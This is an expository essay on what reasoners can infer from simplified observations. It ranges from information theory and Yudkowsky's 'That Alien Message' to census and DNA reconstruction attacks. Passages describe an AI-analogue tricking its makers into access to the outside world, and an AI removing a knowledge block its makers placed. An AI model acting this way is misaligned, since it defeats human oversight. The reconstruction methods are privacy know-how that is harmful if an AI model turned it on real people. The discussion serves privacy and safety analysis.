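# Reconstructing hidden facts from coarse, redacted or aggregated observations

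## What it means for an observation to withhold a fact

People often simplify data before they pass it on. A statistics office publishes totals instead of individual records, a hospital removes the names from its case notes, and an engineer gives a robot's planning software a list of rooms instead of a video feed. They usually do this for convenience, but sometimes they want to keep the recipient from learning a fact. Then it matters whether the simplification removed the fact or only made it hard to work out. Researchers in statistics, cryptography, robotics and machine learning have studied this problem. It also matters for designing AI systems, because a designer who wants a system to know less about its surroundings, or the people in them, can give it simpler observations.

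Some systems that guide robots through buildings work from descriptions that leave facts out. *UniPlan* (2026) describes a planner, built on a language model, that reads text instead of camera images. The developers replaced each image of a piece of furniture or equipment with a written description and arranged the descriptions in a graph of places and the connections between them. The graph initially omits the robot's positions and hides the details of each piece until the planner requests them. In *Semantic Area Graph Reasoning for Multi-Robot Language-Guided Search* (2026), a language model directs several robots from a list that gives each room's type, its neighbours, the robots assigned to it and the unexplored space at its edges. *Hierarchical Floorplan-Guided Vision-Language Exploration for Embodied Question Answering* (2026) reduces a floor plan further, to labelled rooms and the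 links between adjacent ones, without distances or the robot's location.

These summaries are made for practical reasons. A smaller graph is quicker to search, and a robot does not need to locate itself on a plan that has no distances. But a designer who wanted to hide facts from a planner might give it the same summaries, and it is not obvious which facts the summaries would hide.

### Percepts, hidden states and observation maps

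A percept is what a system observes at one moment, in these cases the list or graph of rooms. The hidden state is every fact about the world that is not explicit in the percept, such as who is in which room. An observation map is the rule, fixed or random, that turns the state of the world into a percept.

LaValle (2020), in *11.1.1 Sensors*, part of a textbook on robot planning, writes this rule as a function h from states to readings. The preimage of a reading y is the set of all states x that would produce it, that is, those for which h(x) = y. A sensor that always returns 0 has a single preimage, the whole set of states. A sensor that returns only whether a number is odd or even has two. A one-to-one map withholds nothing from a reasoner who knows it, however cryptic the readings look, because each preimage holds exactly one state. Swapping room names for code numbers is one such map.

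Designers can simplify an observation by coarsening, redaction or aggregation. Coarsening makes values less precise, as when a thermometer gives only whole degrees. Redaction removes parts of the observation. For example, one of LaValle's sensors returns only the first number of a pair, so the second could be anything. Aggregation replaces individual records with totals, such as a head count for each floor.

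Any of these can hide more in one state than in another. LaValle describes a sensor that returns only the sign of a whole number, which leaves infinitely many candidates when the number is positive or negative but exactly one when it is zero. Similarly, a head count of three on a floor with ten rooms leaves many possibilities for which rooms are occupied, while a count of zero shows that every room is empty.

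Under a random map that adds −1, 0 or 1 to the true number, a reading of 7 leaves 6, 7 and 8 as candidates. LaValle shows that a mild disturbance can make an odd/even sensor useless, because either reading becomes compatible with either answer. This holds only if the reasoner doesn't know how the disturbance behaves. A reasoner who knows that it flips the answer one time in ten can still expect the reading to be right nine times in ten.

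### Counting what is left

A preimage lists the states that remain possible, and Bayes' rule gives their probabilities. With s for a state and o for a percept, the rule is

P(s | o) = P(o | s) × P(s) / P(o)

Here P(s) is the probability the reasoner assigned to the state beforehand, P(o | s) is the probability that the observation map produces this percept in that state, and P(o) is the overall probability of the percept. The probabilities P(s | o) over all states make up the posterior, which is what the reasoner should believe after seeing the percept.

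A building has two wings, with two floors in each wing and two rooms on each floor. Somebody is in one of the eight rooms, all equally likely. An observation shows that the person is in the east wing. P(o | s) is 1 for the four rooms in the east wing and 0 for the other four, so P(o) is 1/2. The probability of each east-wing room therefore rises from 1/8 to (1 × 1/8) / (1/2) = 1/4.

Entropy condenses such a set of probabilities into one figure for uncertainty. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, a graduate textbook, define it as the average of log 1/P(s):

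H(S) = Σ P(s) log₂ (1/P(s))

Entropy is measured in bits. For n equally likely possibilities it is log₂ n, so eight rooms give 3 bits and four rooms give 2. Mutual information is the average drop in entropy from observing a percept O, I(S;O) = H(S) − H(S | O), where H(S | O) is the average entropy remaining after the observation. The percept that gives the wing narrows eight rooms to four, so it carries 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

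Suppose a later observation reveals the floor. Two rooms remain possible, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The reasoner then checks the maintenance schedule and finds that the owner has closed one of the two for repairs.

| What the reasoner has | Rooms still possible | Chance of naming the right room | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| The wing | 4 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
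| The wing and the floor | 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| The wing, the floor and the closure | 1 | Certain | 0 |

Neither observation identified the room, but together they narrowed it to two equally likely rooms. A maintenance schedule then revealed which one it was, and a designer worried about the occupant's privacy could easily have overlooked that schedule.

Polyanskiy and Wu show that the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a value is between its entropy in bits and that entropy plus one. Finding which of four equally likely rooms someone is in takes two questions. If the person's habits make the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, and asking about the rooms from most to least likely takes 1.75 questions on average.

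Entropy and mutual information are averages, which is a weakness when the aim is to protect somebody. A percept that gives only whether room 1 is occupied carries about 0.54 bits about which of the eight rooms the person is in, roughly half as much as a percept that gives the wing. But one time in eight it reveals the person's room. A single observation can also increase uncertainty, even though observing reduces it on average. In an example from Polyanskiy and Wu, one particular observation lowers the probability of an outcome from 3/4 to 1/2.

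### What no computation can add

Let Z be anything that a reasoner works out from the percept, whether a guess, a written analysis or the result of a year of simulation. If Z depends on the state only through the percept, then

I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;O)

This is the data-processing inequality, which Yao Xie summarizes in lecture notes for an information theory course at Duke University: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

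The proof is short. Polyanskiy and Wu count the information that O and Z together carry about S, in both possible orders:

I(S;O) + I(S;Z | O) = I(S;Z) + I(S;O | Z)

The term I(S;Z | O) measures what Z adds about the state once the percept is known. It is zero because the reasoner made Z using only the percept and, possibly, coin flips unrelated to the state. The term I(S;O | Z) cannot be negative, so I(S;Z) cannot be larger than I(S;O). In the eight-room building, a reasoner that knows only the wing can name the right room at most one time in four. Using a bigger model or running it longer does not raise this limit.

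The inequality also applies to the designer's step. A summary made from camera images cannot carry more information about the occupant than the images did, but it may carry just as much. If a lit window is the only visible sign of where somebody is, a list of lit windows is as useful as the photographs for finding them, and much smaller. Statisticians call a summary that loses no information about the quantity of interest a sufficient statistic. Making data smaller therefore does not by itself withhold anything. Adding noise is more dependable. By a stronger form of the inequality in Polyanskiy and Wu, flipping a yes-or-no percept one time in ten leaves at most 64 per cent of the information it carried about the state.

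All of this assumes that the reasoner never sees the original. Zhang and Shell (2018), in *Complete characterization of a class of privacy-preserving tracking problems*, study a robot that must follow a giant panda closely enough to be useful to conservation staff, while poachers may be reading everything the robot records. The sensor itself has to be coarse, because the poachers may have tampered with any software that blurs the data afterwards.

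In the simplest version, the panda lives on a line and the robot knows an interval that contains it. The interval grows as the panda moves, and the sensor then divides it into parts and reports which one contains the panda. Zhang and Shell prove that some combinations of limits on the interval's length are impossible to meet however many parts the sensor can distinguish, so a designer cannot assume that a suitable observation map exists. Suppose the interval must stay at least 3 kilometres long to protect the panda from poachers and at most 4 kilometres long to be useful to conservation staff, and the panda can move up to 1 kilometre either way between readings. An interval of 3 kilometres grows to 5, which is too long if the sensor leaves it whole. If the sensor divides it, at least one part is 2.5 kilometres or shorter, which is too short. Starting from 4 kilometres delays the failure by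 only one step.

### Absent, or present and hard to extract

The data-processing inequality limits how much information about a fact can be recovered from a percept, but it does not determine how much effort the recovery takes. Discussions of privacy often confuse the claim that the percept does not contain the fact with the claim that nobody will manage to recover the fact from it.

Encrypted messages can contain information that a reader is unable to use. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they look like noise to an ordinary reader. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a family V of prediction rules that a reasoner can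 run. It is the amount by which the data reduce the lowest average error that any rule in V can achieve, where error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. When V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. When V contains only language-processing functions, decrypting an RSA-encrypted text raises its usable information about its topic from almost none to a good deal.

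Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information, and they describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) rejects that description, arguing that processing only makes existing information easier to use. The second view seems better, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and decrypting a message does not change its mutual information with the plans.

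Two properties of the measure matter most to a designer. First, if the percept is statistically independent of the state, its usable information is zero for every family V, so no reasoner can recover the fact without other sources. Second, enlarging V can lower the error a reasoner achieves with the percept but never raise it, so protection that relies on difficulty may last a long time, but better reasoners can only weaken it.

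Difficulty can still be a very strong protection. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long sequence. No test that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) can distinguish the sequence from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage, but anyone who has the seed can predict every digit. Finzi and colleagues infer that how much information data hold depends on the observer, though they note that such generators are only conjectured to exist. There is no comparable theory of how hard it is to recover a rounded reading or a deleted name.

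Even a sound cryptographic function can fail to hide a fact when there are few candidates. One-way functions are easy to compute and, cryptographers assume, infeasible to invert. Suppose a designer puts the occupied room's number through a publicly known one-way function and releases the output. A reasoner can identify the room without inverting the function by putting all eight room numbers through it and looking for the matching output.

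### How a stronger reasoner still gains

A stronger reasoner can therefore extract more from the percept, up to the limit that the percept sets. It can also draw on side knowledge, meaning whatever it knows or can look up apart from the percept. In *Active Semantic Perception* (2025), language models use what they have learned about how buildings are laid out to fill in the parts of a building that a robot has not yet seen. They infer some regions with high confidence and leave others ambiguous. *Hierarchical Floorplan-Guided Vision-Language Exploration for Embodied Question Answering* also relies on regularities in building layout. It uses only labels and connections to judge which rooms are likely to lead to the place a question is about, and it allows for plans with missing rooms and wrong labels.

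Side knowledge can also make a percept informative when the percept alone reveals nothing. Polyanskiy and Wu give the mathematical case, adapted here to the building. A guard picks a wing by tossing a coin, and the percept gives only whether the guard and the occupant are in the same wing. This carries zero bits about the occupant for someone who does not know where the guard is, but it reveals the occupant's wing to someone who does. The guard's location alone is equally uninformative. A designer who checked only the percept would have found it safe. The data-processing inequality still holds, but the limit it sets on information applies to the percept and the side knowledge together, and the designer controls only the percept. Differential privacy, a property of randomised releases, is meant to limit what a release adds, whatever the reasoner already knows.

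A reasoner that can act can also gather new percepts. The planner in *UniPlan* begins with a folded graph, and each time it expands an item it receives the names, categories and attributes of the objects there. That new percept is not computed from the old one, so the old limit does not apply to it. In the building example, an agent that can walk down a corridor can remove the 2 bits of uncertainty left after the first percept by making two well-chosen yes-or-no observations. Over a long run, the belief state, which is the posterior given the whole history of observations and actions, may narrow to a single possibility even if every percept was vague.

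Several kinds of evidence help show how far these advantages reach in practice. Thought experiments about ideal reasoners can expose a hidden assumption, often one about side knowledge, but they don't measure any actual system. Proofs of recovery establish that, under stated conditions, the published totals determine the underlying records, so the information was never absent. Proofs of protection limit what any reasoner can gain from a release, but they also depend on their conditions. A successful attack on data that an organisation actually published shows that hidden facts can be recovered from that release. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that they can't be, since the next attacker may have more computing power or a better maintenance schedule. Controlled experiments with language models, reinforcement-learning agents and agents with memory can vary the percept, the reasoner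 and the side knowledge one at a time to show where a gain comes from, though the figures apply only to the models and tasks tested.

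## Thought experiments about inferring much from little

The data-processing inequality limits what any reasoner can learn from an observation, but people may badly misjudge how high the limit is. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes this argument with a short story. Each second, a star somewhere in the sky becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Astronomers on an Earth with many people as intelligent as Einstein record each change as a bit. The bits fall into groups of 32, and groups 512 places apart closely resemble each other, so the astronomers conclude that they are receiving a grid 512 cells wide. The grid ends after 256 rows, or about 4.2 million bits. A second grid arrives ten years later, and others follow.

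After years of analysis, two theories of the first grid remain. One treats it as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, the other as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. The first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to show that the projection theory is right. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, the fourth adds little, and the later ones look almost exactly as the physicists predicted. People eventually work out that the senders are not very intelligent and are running Earth as a simulation, and they trick the senders into giving them access to the outside world. The humans stand for an AI system and the senders for its makers.

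Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, within three frames. The theory would compete with Newtonian mechanics and was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", but it would be "under direct consideration". He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed how grass bends.

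The difference between considering a theory and believing it matters here. Let R be general relativity, N Newtonian gravity and o the three frames. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

P(R | o) / P(N | o) = [P(o | R) / P(o | N)] × [P(R) / P(N)]

The two theories predict the same pixels for an apple falling in a garden, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the frames do not change the odds. A reasoner that takes relativity seriously after three frames does so because its prior already gave the theory some weight. Similarly, someone looking for a person in a building with eight rooms considers all eight before observing anything, but this does not reveal which room the person is in.

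Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits. One more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. (Strictly, the last condition should be statistical independence, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.) He objects that people hear "limited" and imagine a limit near human performance. His standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data and that no computer can carry out in full. In the usual version, a program L bits long gets a prior weight of 2 to the power −L, so shorter explanations start with more weight.

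Using data efficiently can greatly reduce how much of it a reasoner needs. Starting from a billion equally likely hypotheses, a reasoner that eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses with each bit needs 30 bits to find the right one, while a reasoner that eliminates only a quarter needs about 72. But efficiency can't replace missing data. In the story, a planet of brilliant physicists spends ten years on the first grid without being able to choose between the two theories, then chooses almost at once after receiving 128 new bits. The physicists also have a great deal of side knowledge. As several commenters on *That Alien Message* objected, they grew up in a physical world and inherited its mathematics and science, whereas the superintelligence has only the webcam's frames.

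### What a webcam records

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed reply. The physicist interprets Yudkowsky as claiming that the superintelligence would assign these theories substantial probability, but acknowledges that Yudkowsky may have meant only that it would invent the equations. The physicist also grants that the system can decode the images.

On this account the first few frames are very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its middle shift further than those near its edge, some vanish on one side and new ones appear on the other. That is good evidence of a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame makes acceleration visible. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the apple's positions and Δt is the time between frames, its acceleration is

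(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

Three frames give only one value for the acceleration, so they cannot show whether it is constant. More frames can, but eventually they only confirm what the reasoner already expects.

Newton's law of gravity is the much stronger claim that masses attract one another with a force that falls with the square of the distance. Two apples dropped side by side don't visibly approach each other, which titotal counts as evidence against attraction for a reasoner that has never heard of the Earth. For 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. The acceleration in the reply is ten times too small, but even at the correct value each apple would move only about a nanometre in ten seconds, too little for the webcam to detect. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects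 in a laboratory, using a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

The webcam also cannot show how gravity varies with distance. An inverse-square force is slightly stronger near the ground than a metre above it, so after falling one metre the apple is about 50 nanometres ahead of where a constant force would put it. If the picture covers a metre of height with 2,000 rows of pixels, that gap is one ten-thousandth of a pixel. An inverse-cube law or a constant force would fit the video equally well.

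Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, and simpler explanations are available. The ground might pull on everything equally, objects might accelerate downwards by nature, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Einstein developed general relativity from the observation that gravity and acceleration feel the same from inside, so a reasoner that thought of the spaceship would have a route to the theory, but still no evidence for it. That evidence came from a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and from starlight that bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree, as it passes the Sun.

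Whether Newton's theory is simpler than Einstein's depends on how one measures simplicity. Newton's law uses fewer symbols and is much easier to compute, and titotal sees no reason to consider relativity when simpler physics explains everything in the frames. Defenders of Yudkowsky answer that Solomonoff induction penalises long descriptions, not slow calculations, and that Einstein's field equations are short for someone who already knows the geometry of curved spaces. But that knowledge has to come from somewhere. Relativity looks natural to a physicist who must also explain why light has the same speed for every observer, and three frames of an apple give no reason to think it does.

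Colour looks like a promising source of extra physics, since the spectrum of light depends on what emitted it and what it passed through. But a camera reduces the spectrum at each pixel to three numbers. If I(λ) is the intensity of the light at wavelength λ and r(λ) is the sensitivity of the red sensor, the red value is

R = ∫ I(λ) r(λ) dλ

and green and blue work the same way. This is aggregation. Pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green can produce the same three totals, and no analysis of that pixel alone can distinguish them. Even with the full spectrum, titotal adds, a reasoner would need the concept of temperature to recognise the light of a hot body. Grass presents a similar problem, because its shape depends on its density, its stiffness and the structure of its cells, and the camera measures none of them.

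The reply ends by revealing that both of its illustrations, an apple and a field of grass, are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner that inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them. Worlds with quite different laws can therefore produce the same picture.

### What the rest of the picture gives away

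Readers who defended Yudkowsky pointed out that most photographs contain more than an apple. Shadows reveal where the light comes from, water droplets bend it, and denser air slows a falling object more. Even a computer-generated apple is evidence that someone makes pictures of apples. One commenter on *That Alien Message* suggested that lens flares would reveal something about the camera and that the colour channels would show which colours its makers can see. Another replied that the resolution might be too low to measure air resistance, and that identifying minerals from first principles could take more computation than is feasible.

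These clues make it harder to list everything a percept discloses, and a designer who checks only the apple will miss some of them. But they are not necessarily enough to infer general relativity. An ordinary camera records spectral lines and diffraction patterns very faintly if at all, usually below its own noise.

Yudkowsky's passage also leaves out the information needed to get from physical laws to pixels. A complete explanation of the video has to specify a planet, an apple, a camera pointing at it and the way the camera turns light into numbers. Solomonoff induction counts the length of all this, and these bridging rules probably take far more bits than the laws of physics. The method could therefore favour worse physics if the rules connecting it to the pixels were shorter. Defenders estimate that the rules would fit into a megabyte or so. An uncompressed colour frame of 1,280 by 720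 pixels is about 2.8 megabytes, so on their view a few frames might suffice. But most of that data is redundant, since neighbouring pixels are usually alike, and much of the rest describes the pattern on the apple's skin. Nobody in the debate measured the length of the rules or the amount of useful information in a frame.

Compression raises a further problem. Video files usually store changes from one frame to the next instead of a grid of colours, and they leave out details that viewers are unlikely to notice. Those details are absent from the file, however able the reasoner is. The format only makes the remaining information harder to extract, and sometimes only slightly harder. With uncompressed pixels, for example, a reasoner could try every possible row length and keep the one that makes vertically adjacent pixels most alike. Engineers also tend to decode images before giving them to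 an AI system, which removes this difficulty.

Readers attempted one small test of this kind. In *Contest: An Alien Message* (2022), an organiser published a binary file without explaining it and gave people two weeks to work out how it was made. The organiser reported in *Alien Message Contest Solution* that they needed only two days. The file held ordinary floating-point numbers generated by a variant of a tag system, a simple rule that repeatedly removes items from the front of a queue and adds new ones at the back. One solver noticed that some numbers were half of earlier ones, then found that others were the difference between two neighbours, or their product plus one. A participant complained that the encoding was trivial. The result is still informative about one case, a short, exact rule whose output is complete and free of noise. Webcam video is very different, and the solvers already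 knew how computers store numbers.

### The same frames with more side knowledge

The superintelligences imagined by Yudkowsky and titotal both start with no knowledge of the world. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including physics textbooks, so they don't have to work out relativity from a falling apple. Designers who simplify percepts usually want to hide particular facts, such as who is in a room, rather than the laws of nature. A reasoner that already knows those laws can use them to infer such facts.

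The falling apple shows how much difference side knowledge can make. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and the apple accelerates at 22 pixels per frame per frame. On its own, this figure gives no physical scale, but a reasoner that knows the frame rate and the strength of gravity on Earth can calculate that it equals 9.8/30² metres, or about 11 millimetres, per frame per frame. Each pixel therefore covers about half a millimetre at the apple's distance, and an apple 160 pixels wide is about 8 centimetres across.

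titotal concedes that no real system would be as deprived as the one in the thought experiment. The argument about three frames is therefore weak reassurance for a designer, even where it is right. Yudkowsky's story is equally weak as a forecast. Neither author calculates how many frames a reasoner would need for a given accuracy or how often it would be wrong.

### Excluding a single fact

A designer could instead try to restrict the reasoner without changing what it observes. In *Epistemic exclusion*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) considers an AI system that does not model some part of reality, or models it only in a deliberately limited way. For example, a system might avoid modeling human minds in detail so that it cannot manipulate its programmers. He wrote that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that the system would keep when reflecting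 on itself.

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI system that predicts everything in the world very well except the contents of your basement. This is hard to build because the basement affects other things. If the house used 30 kilowatt-hours yesterday and the appliances upstairs account for 18, something in the basement used the other 12. A system that predicts the electricity bill accurately has to allow for those 12. Yudkowsky suspects that simple attempts to exclude the basement would produce a system with some other internal structure that does the same job as a model of the basement, even if it isn't technically one.

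He also imagines an excellent mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. The mathematician could find out immediately by casting out nines, the rule that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so it is divisible by 9 and not prime. Even without that rule, the mathematician could multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) and get 333, so staying ignorant would mean giving up more ordinary arithmetic.

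A designer can hide more of the basement by withholding the meter readings, though this makes predictions about the bill less accurate. Withholding percepts can't hide the answer about 333, because that answer follows from the definitions of the numbers. A reasoner with unlimited computation would already know it, so only a limit on its reasoning can keep it ignorant.

A system might also remove an exclusion that it discovers. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes an AI system whose makers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences, in case one of them manipulates it. The system notices the block, cannot rule out that a hostile superintelligence put it there while posing as its makers, and removes it to be safe. The author acknowledges that this is only one scenario, and it depends on a system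 able to inspect and rewrite its own reasoning. Withholding data avoids this particular weakness, because a system that notices the gap still has to get the missing information from somewhere.

Yudkowsky allows that an imperfect exclusion may be good enough. Most practical uses do not require both perfect predictions about everything else and complete ignorance of the excluded part. Somebody who wants to keep the basement private might accept a system that misjudges the electricity bill by a few per cent and can infer how much electricity the basement uses, but not what is plugged in there. The entry gives no method for working out how much accuracy a designer must give up for a given degree of ignorance.

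## Rebuilding individual records from published totals

Suppose a statistics office reports that two people live on a block and that their average age is 35. Their ages must add up to 70, so each can subtract their own age to find the other's. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018) use this example in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* to introduce a more general problem. Each published total is an equation that the underlying records must satisfy. If an office publishes enough totals, only one set of records may satisfy them all.

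### A block with seven residents

Garfinkel and colleagues imagine a block where a fictional agency records each resident's age in whole years, sex, race (black or white) and marital status. The agency publishes nothing about groups of one or two people, so it withholds its figures for single adults, black males, white males, white females and several age groups. It publishes the rest:

| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
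|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

Garfinkel and colleagues count 317,750 possible combinations of ages for the three males, assuming nobody is older than 125. A median of 30 means one of them is 30, and a mean of 44 means the other two ages add up to 102. Only 30 combinations meet both conditions.

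The other rows reduce the 30 combinations to one, and on a block this small a person can do the arithmetic by hand. The four black residents' ages add up to 4 × 48.5 = 194. The three black females' ages add up to 110, the only whole number that gives a mean of 36.7. The one black male is therefore 194 − 110 = 84, although the agency withheld his row because it described so few people. The remaining male must be 132 − 30 − 84 = 18.

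The males aged 18 and 30 must both be white. Since the three white residents' ages add up to 72, the third is a female aged 24. Among the black females, one is 36 and the other two ages add up to 74. Call the younger of these x. In order, the black residents' ages are x, 36, 74 − x and 84, and their median of 51 means that the middle two add up to 102:

36 + (74 − x) = 102, so x = 8

The black females are therefore 8, 36 and 66. Only marital status is left to work out. The six adults' ages add up to 258 and the four married adults' ages to 216, so the two single adults' ages add up to 42, and they must be the residents aged 18 and 24. The agency counts nobody under 15 as married, so the 8-year-old girl is single too.

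Garfinkel and colleagues gave the same problem to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. They translated the table into 6,755 yes-or-no variables and 252,575 conditions. One free solver found the answer in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop, and another in less than a tenth of a second. A solver can also list every solution, and this problem had only one.

Withholding more rows still leaves some information exposed. Without the row for black females, two solutions remain. They have no complete record in common, but both include a white female aged 24 and a married man aged 30. Without the rows for females and males, eight solutions remain. All eight contain the girl of 8, the married women of 36 and 66 and the married man of 84, so those four residents are fully exposed. If the agency withholds only small groups, even a blank cell for single adults reveals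 that there are at most two.

### How rough the answers have to be

The block was easy to reconstruct because the published figures were exact. An agency could publish rougher figures instead, and *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) shows how rough they would need to be to prevent reconstruction.

Suppose a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, with dᵢ = 1 if person i has a certain disease and 0 otherwise. An attacker names a subset q of the people and asks how many of them have the disease. The database gives an answer a(q) that may be wrong by up to E:

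|a(q) − Σ dᵢ| ≤ E, adding up over the people in q

Suppose the attacker asks about every subset, then picks any list of bits c whose subset sums are all within E of the answers. At least one such list exists, because the true list d qualifies. Dinur and Nissim proved that c differs from d in at most 4E places.

To see why, take the set of people for whom d has a 1 and c has a 0. The true sum over this set is the number of people in it, while the sum according to c is 0. Both sums are within E of the same answer, so the set contains at most 2E people. The same reasoning applies to the people for whom d has a 0 and c has a 1, so c and d differ for at most 4E people in total. With a million people and answers that are wrong by up to 2,500, the attacker gets at most 10,000 bits wrong, or 1 per cent.

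This attack is impractical because even 100 people have about 10³⁰ subsets. It proves that the answers contain the information, but not that anyone could extract it. Dinur and Nissim's second attack is practical. The attacker asks about roughly n(log n)² random subsets, and the attack works if E is well below the square root of n. The attacker first finds numbers between 0 and 1 that fit all the answers by solving a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 then gives nearly all the secret bits.

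Random questions work because they usually rule out wrong candidates. Suppose c is wrong about k people. A random subset includes each of them with probability one half, so the sums for c and d typically differ by about √k/2. In a database of a million people, a candidate that is wrong about 10,000 typically misses by about 50. If every answer is accurate to within 10, each question has about a 69 per cent chance of ruling that candidate out. Each further question therefore multiplies a bad candidate's chance of surviving by about 0.31. Since there are at most 2ⁿ candidates, a number of questions proportional to n is enough to eliminate all the bad ones. Allowing fractional values, as the linear program does, takes somewhat more questions.

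| | Asking about every subset | Asking about random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2ⁿ | About n(log n)² |
| Error the attack tolerates | A small fraction of n | Well below √n |
| Computation | A search through up to 2ⁿ candidates | A linear program |

Both attacks assume that every answer stays within the error bound and that the attacker can ask about subsets unrelated to the secret. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* explains that attackers choose these subsets using facts they already know, for example by asking how many people born on odd-numbered days have the disease. A database that answers only a few questions can be much more accurate without exposing everyone. A statistics office chooses its tables in advance and not at random, so the theorem does not show that any particular set of tables can be reversed.

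The theory does predict that systems that answer many questions with little noise will be vulnerable to reconstruction. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes successful attacks on Diffix, a family of commercial systems designed to resist reconstruction with less noise than the theory requires. The required noise is easier to tolerate in large groups than in small ones. For a million people, √n is 1,000, which barely affects a count of 250,000, but for a block of 16 people it is 4, which would spoil most counts.

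### Detecting that somebody is in the data

Tracing attacks use an aggregate to infer whether it includes a particular person's record, without recovering the record itself. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) demonstrated one in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*. Medical studies often published the frequencies of genetic variants among their participants at many thousands of positions in the genome. Someone with a person's DNA sample could use these frequencies to test whether that person had taken part.

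For position j, let Yⱼ be the frequency of the variant in the person's own DNA (0, ½ or 1), Mⱼ its frequency in the study and Pⱼ its frequency in the general population. Homer and colleagues calculate

|Yⱼ − Pⱼ| − |Yⱼ − Mⱼ|

This is positive when the person's DNA is closer to the study than to the general population. The result at any one position means very little, because one participant among 1,000 changes the study's frequency by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But the test averages over all the positions, so the small shifts add up while most of the chance variation cancels out.

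A simpler statistic, the sum of (Yⱼ − Pⱼ)(Mⱼ − Pⱼ), shows how much data the attacker needs. Its average is zero for someone outside the study and √(d/m) standard deviations above zero for a participant, where d is the number of independent positions and m is the number of participants. With 1,000 participants and 25,000 positions, the difference is 5 standard deviations, enough to make a false alarm very unlikely. Real positions are partly correlated, so the attacker needs more of them than this formula suggests. The population frequencies also have to come from people of similar ancestry.

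The attacker already has the person's DNA and learns only that the person took part in the study. But if everyone in it has the same illness, that reveals a diagnosis. The US National Institutes of Health responded by removing such frequencies from public access.

### The attack on the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau attacked its own tables to test whether real totals were as vulnerable as the theory suggested. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023; final version in the Harvard Data Science Review, 2025) gives the fullest account.

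Before tabulating the 2010 answers, the Bureau swapped some households' records between locations. It considered the swapped file of 308,745,538 people confidential. It released only a 10 per cent sample of individual records, and named no area in it with fewer than 100,000 people. But it was much less cautious with totals, and published more than 150 billion statistics, many for single census blocks, some of which have only one resident.

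Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Together, two of the tables give the exact number of males and females on each block in each of 38 age groups. The researchers then had to work out only race, ethnicity and exact ages within the wider groups. On one Alabama block with 16 residents, the tables show 4 white people, 12 black people and no Hispanic people. Other tables break down each race by sex and age, and only one set of 16 records fits all the tables.

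To measure the remaining uncertainty, Abowd and colleagues calculated how much two sets of records could differ while producing the same tables. With ages given in the 38 groups, only one set of records was possible for 70 per cent of inhabited blocks. These blocks are smaller than average and hold 97 million people, about 31 per cent of the population. Nationally, at most 20.1 per cent of the rebuilt records could differ from the swapped file. An outsider could do this calculation with public data and would know which blocks had only one possible set. Two extra tables had raised the number of records known with certainty from 82.9 million to 97 million, and most of the published tables were still unused.

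A record that matches the swapped file may still be wrong about the people who live on the block. Of the rebuilt records, 91.9 per cent matched the original census answers by age group and 46.6 per cent by exact age.

The rebuilt records had no names, so Abowd and colleagues matched them by block, sex and age to a file of named people, then gave each named person the race and ethnicity in the matching record. They counted a re-identification as confirmed if the race and ethnicity agreed with that person's own census answers. They did this with two files of names, one from commercial data sold around 2010 and one from the census itself, which represented an attacker with excellent side knowledge. Precision is the share of an attacker's named guesses that are right.

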